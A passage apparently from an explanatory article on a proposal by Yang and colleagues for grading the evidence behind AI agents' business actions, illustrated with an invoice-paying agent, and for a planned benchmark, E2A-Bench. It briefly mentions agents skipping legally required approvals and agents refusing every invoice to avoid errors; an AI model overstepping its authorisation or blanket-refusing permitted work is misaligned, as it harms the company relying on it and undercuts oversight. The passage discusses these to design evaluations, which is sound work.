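- its predicted consequences;
- the type of evidence behind the prediction;
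- the privacy and authority conditions under which the action is allowed;
- a record of the data and calculations used.

The six types of evidence, called tiers, would prevent an agent from treating a pattern in a log as proof. The table applies them to the question of whether an agent could safely pay small invoices without approval.

| Evidence tier | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Historical association | Past payments without approval rarely went wrong. |
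| Adjusted observational estimate | The risk is still low after allowing for the type of supplier. |
| Quasi-experimental support | Errors didn't rise during a week when the approval system was down. |
| Expert assumption | The head of accounts believes that approval adds little for small invoices. |
| Generator-only conjecture | Errors stayed low in a simulation. |
| Verified intervention | The company tried it on real invoices and measured the result. |

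The tiers describe evidence about an action's consequences, not whether the agent has permission to take it. Even a successful trial wouldn't entitle the agent to skip an approval that the law requires. Yang and colleagues therefore ask for a separate record of who authorised the action and under what conditions. They also want a detailed representation of the process that links events to objects, people, documents and policies, so that an agent can see how changing one invoice might affect a payment that covers several.

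Their most useful demand is that an agent be able to act, defer until it has more evidence, ask for approval, or refuse, and that a test accept any of these when it is right. For example, an agent that has to predict the consequences of payment without a match should say that the evidence is missing if the log contains no such case. They propose a benchmark, E2A-Bench, with incomplete logs, limited access to private data, forbidden actions, and hidden rules that determine the true outcomes. It would also test agents after their earlier decisions had changed the process.

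Yang and colleagues propose this but haven't built the benchmark or shown that agents with such records make better decisions. Scoring restraint fairly will also be difficult, because an agent that refuses every invoice will never make a wrong payment. The benchmark is meant to measure usefulness as well as violations, so its designers will have to decide how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one unauthorised payment, and the answer will differ between a company paying for office supplies and a hospital ordering blood.
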